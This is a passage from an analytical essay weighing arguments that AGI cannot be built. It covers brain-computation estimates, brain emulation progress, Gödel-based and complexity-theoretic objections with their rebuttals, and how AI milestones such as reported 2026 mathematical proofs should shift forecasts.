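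Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to match the human brain, and put the chance that it would take more than 10^21 at less than 10%. Carlsmith, a philosopher rather than a neuroscientist, warned that the experts who agreed to talk may have favoured low estimates.

Suppose a chip performing 10^15 operations a second rents for $3 an hour, roughly the price in 2025. If one such chip can match a brain, AGI would cost far less than a human engineer at $120 an hour. If matching a brain takes 10^21 operations a second, the upper end of what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed, AGI would need a million chips and cost $3 million an hour. Computation would have to become 25,000 times cheaper before AGI could compete with the engineer on price. Nobody can tell from the brain which figure is right, because nobody knows how much of its activity a program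 has to reproduce.

Those are the amounts of computation needed to run a finished program, and finding the program could take far more. The 10^41 operations in Davidson's evolution rule come from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft. Cotra assumed that all the animals alive at a given time together perform about 10^25 operations a second, and multiplied this by roughly 10^16 seconds, or hundreds of millions of years. The total is about 300 quadrillion times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

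Shulman and Bostrom made a similar estimate by assuming that 10^25 neurons were alive at any time over a billion years. They wrote that repeating this in a year would require a computer to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second. The low figure seems to be a mistake, because their inputs give 10^34. Correcting it gives a total of about 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 operations, so Cotra's estimate is just below this range.

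Engineers could avoid much of this computation, because much of evolution, such as the endless contest between immune systems and parasites, had little to do with intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom couldn't tell whether a better search would need 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25 times less computation. The estimate of 10^41 operations could also be too low. If evolution produces intelligence on only one in a million similar planets, a search would need about 10^47 operations to be reasonably sure of repeating its success. Evolution is therefore good evidence that a search can find general intelligence, but poor evidence that people can do enough computation to find it that way.

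### How far brain simulation has come

Copying a brain would avoid the search. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them through the same internal causes. By late 2026 scientists had simulated brains at every scale from worm to human, but hadn't fully emulated any.

| Animal | Neurons | Example of a simulation | Share of the brain's wiring that scientists have mapped |
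|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Whole nervous system, controlling a simulated body | All |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain, controlling a simulated body | All |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 9 million neurons of the cortex, at 1/32 of natural speed | 0.2% |
| Human | About 86 billion | All neurons with simplified connections, at 1/120 of natural speed | 0.00007% |

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems attracted attention with a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and then ate. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team connected an existing model of the fly's brain, with about 50 million connections, to an existing model of its body. All the neurons in the brain model follow the same simple rule. A few of them steer the body, and separately trained controllers move the legs.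 The brain model can't learn, and hunger and hormones have no effect on it.

Two weeks later, a team at the University of Washington showed that a lifelike video proves little. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. They left the worm's wiring unchanged and trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's neurons into leg movements. The fly walked realistically, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's, because the trained network did all the learning.

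Their experiment produced realistic walking without a faithful copy of any brain, so realistic behaviour alone doesn't show that an animal has been emulated. The result is mildly encouraging for AGI, which only has to behave in the right way, though walking is a long way from general intelligence.

A wiring map also leaves out much of what a faithful copy needs. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that the map gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not how strong or fast those connections are, or the neurons' electrical properties. Scientists have to record living brains to measure these. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons simultaneously at single-neuron resolution.

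The simulations of larger brains fill these gaps with guesses. The mouse simulation ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku and included 26 billion connections in 86 brain regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), which worked on it with the Allen Institute in Seattle. Researchers at Fudan University in China ran the human simulation on 14,000 graphics chips in 2024, according to Asimov Press's *Building Brains on a Computer*. They inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one of their own brains, and gave each neuron an average of 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. *CerebroSim* (September 2026) presented a simulator that handles about 100 trillion connections, which is within the range of estimates for a human brain. Computers can therefore already run a simulation the size of a brain, but nobody has the data to make it work like a real one.

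Mapping brains is getting cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a neuron cost $16,500 in the original worm map and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, expected a complete map of a mouse brain to cost billions of dollars and take up to 17 years. Asimov Press now thinks $100 million and five years might be enough. That is about $1.40 a neuron, and at that price mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion. Human neurons are larger, so the real cost would probably be higher, but people would pay it only once and could then run as many copies as they liked.

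Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so slow progress is only weak evidence that emulation can't be done.

### What the brain rules out

The brain is strong evidence against the claim that physics forbids general intelligence. It is also fairly strong evidence against a mathematical barrier or a limit specific to digital computers, because either would mean that the brain does something computers can't reproduce. A sceptic can still believe the brain does this, but only by claiming that it violates the physical Church–Turing thesis or relies on quantum effects too complex for ordinary chips to simulate.

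The brain is much weaker evidence against the view that AGI will always cost too much to develop or run. It shows that intelligence can run on very little power, but evolution needed a long search to produce the brain, and estimates of the computation needed to match it differ by a factor of a million or more. The brain is no evidence about whether governments will ban AGI or people will lose interest in it.

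Davidson had already considered human intelligence when he chose his 10% weight on impossibility, so lowering that figure because of the brain would count the same evidence twice. The rough 12% figure from the Japanese surveys can be adjusted for the brain, because it comes from technical goals in general, many of which have no working example in nature. Suppose that 4 of those 12 percentage points represent barriers in physics, mathematics or digital computing, and the other 8 represent cost and difficulty. If the evidence from the brain cuts the 4 points to 0.4 and everything else stays the same, the weight on impossibility falls to 8.4/96.4, or about 9%. Almost all of that 9% is the chance that AGI is too costly or too difficult, and the brain is least informative about those barriers.

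## Theoretical arguments that AGI cannot be built

The human brain shows that a physical object can have general intelligence. A proof that AGI is impossible must therefore show either that no program can do what the brain does or that people can never find a program that can. The best-known attempts draw on mathematical logic, the physics of complex systems and the theory of computation.

### Gödel's theorem and human insight

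In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system contains a proof of every truth of arithmetic. A formal system is a fixed list of axioms and rules of proof, precise enough for a program to check any proof. It is consistent if its rules never lead to a contradiction. Adding more axioms will still leave some true statement about whole numbers without a proof.

Roger Penrose explains the idea with programs that run forever. Suppose a program called Checker examines other programs and certifies some of them as never stopping. It may give no verdict on hard cases, but it never certifies a program that stops. A program P runs Checker on P's own code, stops if Checker certifies P, and otherwise keeps running. If Checker certified P, P would stop, and the certificate would be false. Checker therefore never certifies P, and P runs forever. We have just worked out a truth that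 Checker cannot certify. Someone could improve Checker so that it certifies P, but the same method would then produce a new program that the improved version cannot certify.

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no machine can be a copy of his mind. For any machine said to reason exactly as he does, Lucas claimed he could construct a statement that the machine cannot prove but that he can see is true. Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and critics of AGI still use it, as in *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025).

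Lucas's argument works only if he can see that the statement is true. We know that P runs forever only because we assumed that Checker never makes a mistake. A careful reader could confirm this from the code if Checker were short, but a Checker that captured everything human mathematicians can work out might be as complicated as a brain, and nobody could confirm that it was always right. All anyone could prove is that *if* Checker is always right, P runs forever. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, a year before Lucas's paper appeared. A program can prove that conditional statement too. In 1986 the computer scientist Natarajan Shankar used a computer to check every step of a proof of Gödel's theorem itself.

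People are also unreliable judges of whether their own rules are consistent. In 1893 Gottlob Frege, one of the best logicians of his time, published a system that he hoped would derive arithmetic from pure logic. He missed a contradiction in its axioms for nine years, until Bertrand Russell pointed it out in a letter in June 1902, when the second volume was already at the printer.

Lucas answered that people can't be inconsistent machines, because in standard logic a contradiction can be used to prove any statement, including 2 + 2 = 5, and people don't believe everything. When they notice a contradiction, they look for the mistake. But a program can also detect that two of its conclusions conflict and withdraw one. Gödel's theorem sets no limit on a program that is allowed to be wrong sometimes. Alan Turing had already said in a 1947 lecture that a machine can't be both infallible and intelligent.

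In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose gave an argument meant to work without inspecting the machine. Suppose I know that I am a particular program and that my mathematical reasoning is sound. Then I also know that the program is sound, which lets me prove a statement that no such program could prove, so I can't be that program. David Chalmers replied in a 1995 review that the contradiction comes from claiming to know that one's own reasoning is sound, and that it would arise even for a mind that was not a program.

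A puzzle adapted from one that the philosopher C. H. Whiteley put to Lucas in 1962 shows how. Consider the sentence "Lucas will never believe this sentence". If Lucas believed it, it would be false. If he is certain that he never believes anything false, he can conclude that he will never believe the sentence. But that conclusion is the sentence itself, so he now believes it, and it is false. The puzzle doesn't involve machines. The rest of us can see that the sentence is true as long as Lucas doesn't believe it, but that doesn't make our minds more powerful than his.

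The argument also applies only to mathematicians with unlimited time. Real mathematicians will write only a finite number of proofs before humans die out, and a single formal system could contain all of them. Gödel's theorem can distinguish a machine from an ideal mathematician who proves theorems forever, but AGI only has to match real mathematicians.

Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, they would have shown only that digital computers can't match the mind. According to Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Penrose allows that human thought may be a kind of computation that ordinary computers can't perform. Lucas and Penrose's argument would rule out AGI in Davidson's sense, but not Chalmers's alternative of a machine built on the same exotic physics as the brain. The previous section's example left 0.4 percentage points for barriers in physics, mathematics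 or digital computing. That figure already includes the chance that Penrose is right, so a forecaster who added more for it would count it twice.

### Systems too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that AGI is mathematically impossible. They answered their critics in an October 2026 essay, *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They start from the premise that computers run algorithms and that algorithms implement mathematical models. Human intelligence, they say, comes from a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, so they conclude that no program can reproduce what the whole system does. They are strict materialists, so their argument doesn't rely on a non-physical mind, and they say it has nothing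 to do with the speed of computers.

An organism is a complex system in their sense. Its parts depend on one another, energy keeps flowing through it, the same event has different effects in different contexts, and even the range of possible states changes over time. A mechanical clock is only complicated, because it has many parts but a few equations describe its behaviour.

The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Rolling a die is ergodic, because one person who rolls it 10,000 times will get nearly the same average as 10,000 people who each roll it once.

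Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a process that isn't ergodic from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. These average 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But someone who plays for a long time will win about half the rounds. A win and a loss together multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a decline of about 5% a round. The table shows results for players who each start with $100.

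| Rounds | Average wealth | Median wealth | Players with more than $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110 | $90 | 25% |
| 10 | $163 | $59 | 38% |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 | 14% |

After 100 rounds, a few lucky players hold nearly all the money and most have almost nothing. Anyone who used the average across all players to predict their own future would be badly wrong.

Landgrebe and Smith think that machine learning makes a mistake of this kind. Training adjusts a program until it makes few errors on a set of examples. Statistical theory guarantees that the program will do about as well on new examples if they come from the same distribution, meaning that each sort of case turns up as often as before. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are not ergodic, so the future never follows the distribution of the past, and the guarantee never applies to human intelligence.

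But a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to model. A single line of code describes the gamble perfectly. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, but say that the example doesn't carry over to real complex systems. A program can also learn to predict some non-ergodic processes. Suppose someone picks at random between a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, then tosses the chosen coin forever. The long-run share of heads will be 90% or 10%, never the 50% average across both coins, so the process is not ergodic. Yet after 20 tosses a program could tell with near certainty which coin was chosen, and predict later tosses as well as anyone could. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need a stronger claim than non-ergodicity, namely that the world changes in ways from which no program can learn enough.

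Losing the guarantee doesn't establish that claim, because a program without a guarantee may still succeed. A doctor who qualified in 2010 had never seen a case of Covid-19 when the pandemic began, and no statistical theorem guaranteed that the doctor would cope. The doctor's knowledge of viruses and lungs still applied, because some regularities last much longer than others. A program that learned the lasting ones could cope in the same way.

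Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, an ability they call intelligence. This claim makes their argument harder to sustain. Evolution and experience shaped the brain only under past conditions, and it has no complete mathematical model of its surroundings either. If it can deal with new situations anyway, a complete model isn't necessary. They would have to identify something the brain does instead that a program can't do, and in the essay they describe only the result.

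### Simulating a brain and doing its job

The obvious objection to Landgrebe and Smith is that a computer could simulate the brain. They answer that the physical Church–Turing thesis, on which this objection rests, is only a conjecture. They also say that the simulation would need the brain's exact equations and starting state, which means data on every particle in it and on everything it exchanges with its environment. Nobody can measure all that. They don't claim that a computer couldn't calculate the brain's behaviour if it had the data.

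Landgrebe and Smith thus concede that a suitable program exists. The impossibility they call mathematical is that people can never obtain the program, so their argument belongs with those about limits on data and resources.

A simulation needs an exact starting state only to predict what one particular brain will do. Meteorologists can't predict the weather in Paris on a given day next year, because tiny errors in today's measurements grow too fast, but their computer models still produce realistic storms. Similarly, a simulated brain that started in a slightly different state from the original would soon have different thoughts, but it could still be as intelligent.

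Landgrebe and Smith further reply that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events in a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. But an employer who hires an accountant also gets only one course of events, and neither the accountant nor a machine that does the accounts needs to predict the environment in general.

They also argue that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system to work, because a disease or drug that disturbs part of the brain can impair it severely. But the brain tolerates some large losses. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and many of these children still learn to talk and go to school.

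Simulation may not be necessary, because Davidson's definition requires the ability to do tasks, not a copy of a person. A calculator does sums without modelling how people do them. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind trained a program, AlphaZero, to play chess better than any human by having it play against itself, without showing it any human games. It needed the rules of chess and a way to tell who had won. Much other intellectual work doesn't require simulating a person either, because a proof can be valid, a bridge can stand up and software can pass its tests whether or not the machine that designed them thinks like a person.

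Other work, such as teaching, negotiation and therapy, does require anticipating what people will say or feel. Landgrebe and Smith have long argued that conversation is beyond machines because the speakers' intentions and the context keep shifting. But a good therapist has no mathematical model of the patient's brain. Human professionals predict other people partially and approximately, and a machine only has to match them.

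Machine learning can offer partial prediction. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow argues that machine learning models handle complex systems by using probability. Nobody can say exactly how a friend will answer a question, but a program can learn which answers are likely. Landgrebe and Smith would point out that the probabilities themselves keep changing, but a program can keep learning or take account of what has happened so far in a conversation.

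The second edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book, published in 2025, adds the argument that no suitable training data could ever exist for practical intelligence, the skills people use without being conscious of them. Written descriptions leave out most of what a cyclist knows about balance, but a robot can generate its own data by trying to balance and measuring what happens.

Landgrebe and Smith's strongest point is that systems that learn from old data fail when the world changes, and that nobody has proved learning will ever be reliable enough to replace people in every job. This is true, but it is narrower than their conclusion that AGI cannot be built. They also predict that tests with constantly renewed material will show that machines can't cope with anything absent from their training, and they dispute the benchmark scores that suggest otherwise. The performance of actual systems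 can settle that question in a way that the mathematics of ergodicity can't.

### Learning human behaviour from examples

Mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous relationship between inputs and outputs over a limited range. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem doesn't show training will find the right network. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and five colleagues tried to prove that it won't. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, they accept that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a suitable program exists, but claim that finding it by machine learning is intractable.

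The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has advantages that no real engineer has. She can collect as many error-free, unbiased examples of human behaviour as time allows, and can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. A string of n ones and zeros describes the situation, so n measures how complicated situations can be. The length of the program is also limited.

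Dr Ingenia's task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program that chooses a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would. If every situation called for a yes or a no and only one answer was human-like, chance would give 50%. The program has to beat this by a margin, such as 1/n², that doesn't shrink too fast as n grows. With n at 100, it would have to be right 50.01% of the time. The learning method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either.

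To show that this easy-looking task is hard, van Rooij and colleagues link it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples that each pair a string with a yes or a no, and must say which of two cases holds, with a promise that one of them does. Either a short, fast program predicts every answer correctly, or no program of that length predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. The two cases are as far apart as they could be, but finding out whether the perfect program exists may mean searching an enormous number of candidates.

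Shuichi Hirahara proved the necessary result in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022). A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for thousands of well-known problems in scheduling, packing and logic. A method is fast if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no fast methods exist for these problems, though nobody has proved it. The usual fallback is some kind of search, which quickly becomes impractical as problems grow. A computer that tested 10^18 possibilities a second would take about 40,000 years to test every string of 100 ones and zeros, and more than 40 billion years for strings of 120.

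The proof then works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method that solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its examples to the method, as if the strings were situations and the answers were human behaviour.
3. Test the program that the method produces on fresh examples. For a margin of 0.01%, a few hundred million are enough to tell skill from luck. Repeat the whole procedure several times and keep the best program.
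4. If that program beats chance, a perfect program must exist, because the promise rules out anything in between. If it doesn't, no perfect program exists.
5. Dr Ingenia has therefore found a fast way to solve an NP-hard problem, which computer scientists believe to be impossible. So the learning method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that look human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. They add that breaking the mind into separate abilities and learning each one wouldn't help, because combining them would have to be intractable too. They consider real engineers to be in a worse position than Dr Ingenia, the hypothetical engineer in their argument, who works under very favorable conditions.

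### Where the proof changes the subject

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the problem lies in the proof's second step, which feeds the learning method examples that have nothing to do with people. Van Rooij and colleagues first define the distribution of examples as human behaviour, but in the proof they allow it to be almost anything. A method that learned human behaviour might still fail completely on the strange examples of Perfect-vs-Chance, without any contradiction. The proof rules out a universal learner, meaning a method that can learn every pattern for which a short program exists, and computer scientists had known since the 1980s that such a learner is out of reach.

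Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a collection of images. Every step still works, so the proof would also show that no machine can learn to label these photographs, but machines learned to do it well years ago. The same proof would show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Computer scientists usually measure difficulty by the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard, no known fast method solves *every* case of it, but many individual cases, and whole families of cases, may be easy. Suppose a host has to choose guests to satisfy a list of conditions such as "invite Ann or leave out Bob". The general problem is NP-hard if each condition can mention three people, but if each mentions at most two, a computer can solve it quickly for a list of millions of people. A proof that the general problem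 is hard therefore doesn't show whether choosing guests for a particular party is hard, which depends on that party's conditions.

Predicting the shape a protein folds into is NP-hard in general under standard mathematical models, yet DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* explains that natural proteins are a small, very regular subset of possible proteins and look almost nothing like the cases that make the general problem hard. AlphaFold learned from known structures and the evolutionary relationships between proteins, and didn't have to solve the general problem.

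Human behaviour is also highly regular. People speak in grammatical sentences, obey the rules of chess when they play it, and live in a world of solid objects. Whether these regularities make human behaviour learnable depends on facts about people, so a theorem about arbitrary strings cannot settle it.

Van Rooij has stressed that the proof covers only distributions from which a fast process can generate examples, and the human brain is presumably such a process. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes far too little. A fast process can also generate the output of a cryptographic hash function, a formula designed to be as hard as possible to reverse, and nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour resembles such output.

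A defender of the proof could argue that people sometimes behave like an encryption program, since with pen and paper a person can carry out almost any algorithm, including one that encrypts a message with a secret key. No learner could predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy doubts that people can run arbitrary algorithms in their heads, and adds that if they write down the intermediate steps, a program can learn from those steps. Another human couldn't predict the encrypted message without the key either. AGI would need to encrypt messages, which computers already do far better than people, but it wouldn't need to predict the result of encrypting a message with someone else's secret key.

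How hard a pattern is to learn also depends on the learner. *The subset parity learning problem* describes a game in which one player secretly chooses some of the positions in a string of ones and zeros. The other player sees random strings, each marked to show whether the chosen positions contain an even or odd number of ones, and has to learn to predict the mark. With 100 positions there are about 10^30 possible choices. A neural network that learns by making small corrections has almost nothing to guide it, because a guess that is wrong about even one position does no better than chance. But each marked string gives an equation, and a student who knows linear algebra can find the secret from little more than 100 strings.

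The student succeeds because the method suits the pattern. Researchers call this built-in fit an inductive bias. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had an inductive bias suited to images because they looked for the same small features everywhere in a picture. Guerzhoy argues that any proof that AGI cannot be built would have to deal with inductive biases, but accepts that people might never find good ones for AGI.

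Children are evidence that a good learning method exists. Every child learns to behave like a human from a few years of experience, which is much less data than Dr Ingenia, the argument's hypothetical engineer, is allowed to collect. Evolution prepared children's brains for this learning, but Dr Ingenia can use any method, including one with the same preparation. At least one kind of learner can therefore learn human behaviour, and the remaining question is whether engineers can build another.

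Guerzhoy's later paper applies a related argument to evolution. If it is computationally intractable to produce a creature with human-level language, and evolution produced one anyway, then either the standard belief about NP-hard problems is wrong or humans are the result of an exponentially unlikely accident. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt the standard belief. A sceptic can instead accept the accident and appeal to the selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom describe. A sceptic can also object that evolution didn't learn from examples of human behaviour, so its success doesn't contradict a theorem about learning from examples. Children are a better counterexample because they do learn from such examples.

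Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound, meaning that the real task is at least as hard as the idealised one. Guerzhoy answers that they made the task easier in some ways, such as by assuming perfect data, but harder in another, by requiring a method that works on distributions unrelated to people. His reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original proof. He argues that the proof fails to show that AGI is impossible, not that AGI is possible, and that a repaired version would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has.

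If someone did repair the argument, AGI would be impossible only in the sense that no civilisation would have the resources to complete the search. People might still get a suitable program another way, such as by copying a brain. The original paper accepts that AGI is possible in principle, but quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that the same is true of flying pigs.

As it stands, the theorem shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the chance that AGI is impossible. Hirahara's result and the reduction built on it would be true whether engineers build AGI next year or never do, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and Bayes' rule leaves the odds unchanged.

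### Arguments against one kind of machine

Fodor had his own argument from intractability, the frame problem. When something happens, a thinker has to work out which of their beliefs it affects. Someone who hears that a bridge has closed should reconsider their route to work but not their opinion of Mozart. Checking every belief against every event would take far too long, and the general problem is intractable. But Guerzhoy points out that Fodor doesn't claim people always solve it exactly. People often overlook consequences, and a machine that overlooked no more than they do would be good enough.

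Several other prominent arguments concern only language models, which learn to predict the next word in a text. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) compared such models to simpler programs that stitch together common sequences of words. Programs that look only at a fixed number of preceding words can't add arbitrarily long numbers, and language models would share that limit if they worked the same way. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that intelligence needs an internal model of how the world works and that language models don't have one.

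Guerzhoy sorted these and other sceptical arguments by what they would prove. A surprising number amount to the claim that a suitable program exists but a language model won't learn it from a feasible amount of data, though some sound as if they show that no computer could do what people do. Even if that claim is right, engineers could use other data or build another kind of machine, and LeCun has proposed one such design. A forecaster persuaded by these arguments should lower the probability that AGI arrives soon, assuming it is possible, and should raise the probability that it is impossible only if they also think every other kind of machine will fail.

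## What the record of AI systems shows

Nobody has built AGI in seventy years of trying, but researchers have built machines that play chess, translate languages and prove theorems. Davidson deliberately left these achievements out of a model that counts only the years of failure. A forecaster who wants to include them has to decide how much each one should lower the probability that AGI is impossible. That depends on how unlikely the achievement would be if nobody could ever build AGI.

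### What a milestone is worth

Suppose a forecaster puts 10% on AGI being impossible. The forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of reaching a certain milestone in the next ten years if AGI is possible, and a 10% chance if it is impossible. Out of 1,000 futures, AGI is possible in 900, and AI reaches the milestone in 450 of those. AGI is impossible in the other 100, and AI reaches the milestone in 10 of those. If AI does reach the milestone, the forecaster's probability that AGI is impossible falls to 10/460, or about 2%.

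Now suppose that whatever blocks AGI would hardly hinder this milestone, so that the milestone has a 40% chance even if AGI is impossible. Then 40 of the 100 impossible futures include it, and the weight on impossibility falls only to 40/490, or 8%. The machine has done the same thing in both cases, so the difference comes only from the forecaster's view of the barrier.

Forecasters who would lower their weight on impossibility after a success must also raise it if the success doesn't come. In the example with the 10% chance, the milestone doesn't arrive in 450 futures where AGI is possible and 90 where it is impossible, so the weight rises to 90/540, or 17%. With the 40% chance, it rises only to 12%.

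Years without AGI matter much less than milestones. In the slow forecast, which has a first-trial probability of 1/300 and a starting weight of 20% on impossibility, the weight on impossibility was 23.3% in 2020, and six more years without AGI raised it to 23.6%. Those six years have a likelihood ratio of about 1.02 in favour of impossibility. The milestone with a 50% chance if AGI is possible and a 10% chance if it is impossible has a ratio of 5 against impossibility. In that model, cancelling one such milestone would take about 1,450 more years without AGI.

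How much a milestone changes the odds that AGI is possible depends only on the ratio between its chance of happening if AGI is possible and its chance if AGI is impossible. A milestone with chances of 5% and 1% changes the odds by the same factor as one with chances of 50% and 10%. A result can therefore be very surprising and still be weak evidence about whether people can build AGI.

The ratios for several milestones can be multiplied only if reaching one would not make the others more likely if AGI were impossible. Three milestones that meet this condition, with a ratio of 5 each, would together give a ratio of 125 and reduce a 10% chance that AGI is impossible to below 0.1%. But if the same kind of system reaches all three within a few months, one success makes the others likely whether or not AGI is possible, and the three count for little more than one.

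### What people said machines would never do

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". People have repeated the claim about every kind of computer since. In November 2025, Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, asked why language models had not produced a single correct and novel idea in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field, and doubted that a million times more data and computation would change that. Just over a year later, AI systems had proved two of the most famous conjectures in mathematics and computer science. Bouchard never called AGI impossible, but gave it less than one chance in 1,000 of arriving by the end of 2032.

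The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first people to work full time on machine translation, made a stronger claim in 1960. He imagined a story in which a child finds a lost toy box in the pen. Readers know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen, but Bar-Hillel wrote that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out. A machine would need something like an encyclopedia of everyday facts, and he thought supplying one was absurd. Language models now get such sentences right, having learned the facts from enormous amounts of text.

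The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known sceptic of the period, wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND in 1965 and expanded his case in *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. He thought computers could handle tasks with simple formal rules but could not understand ordinary language in context, because people don't do that by following rules. In 1967 he lost a chess game to an MIT program called Mac Hack, and AI researchers kept reminding him of it. He had written only that no program of the time could play even amateur chess, not that none ever would.

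Dreyfus was largely right about the AI of his day, which relied on rules that programmers wrote by hand. By 1992 he accepted that neural networks, which learn from examples, avoided much of his criticism. He still doubted that they would generalise as people do without something like a human body and human needs.

An AI milestone may not bring AGI closer, as Douglas Hofstadter's mistake about chess shows. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could do nothing except play chess. On Hofstadter's view, the victory would have been decisive evidence that AGI is possible. But chess turned out not to need general intelligence, so Deep Blue could easily have been built even if AGI were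 impossible.

Optimists have a poor record too. In 1957 Herbert Simon, who with Allen Newell had written one of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question from the 1930s, but few people outside the field had heard of it. The theorem that an AI system helped to prove in November 2026 was much better known.

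### The proofs of November 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, the proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Two independent groups of Lean experts confirmed the proof the next day.

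In the announcement, which Zvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he guided the work to a promising setting, based on a simpler problem, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told the Hindustan Times that an earlier AI proof, of a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, had combined many ideas that people had already toyed with. At first glance he thought the new proof used something completely different.

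Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a two-by-two grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 grid, each formula has more than six billion such products. The determinant has a shortcut, and the proofs show that the permanent has no comparable one. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic's paper lists an internal Claude model as its author.

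These proofs followed a year of rapid progress on tests. When the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for the model of the same name. Claude had also shown that it could work for days at a time. NDTV describes an 11-day project in which Claude, largely without human help, wrote a 13-million-line, computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

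This record affects each theoretical argument against AGI differently. Lucas and Penrose hold that human mathematical insight goes beyond anything a program can do. A proof in Lean doesn't contradict them outright, because they accept that a program can find proofs within a fixed formal system such as Lean. But people who believed that mathematicians rely on uncomputable insight would hardly have expected a program to do so much of the work on the problem mathematicians most wanted to solve. The program's contribution is fairly strong evidence against their view, though Alpöge's part in the work weakens it a little.

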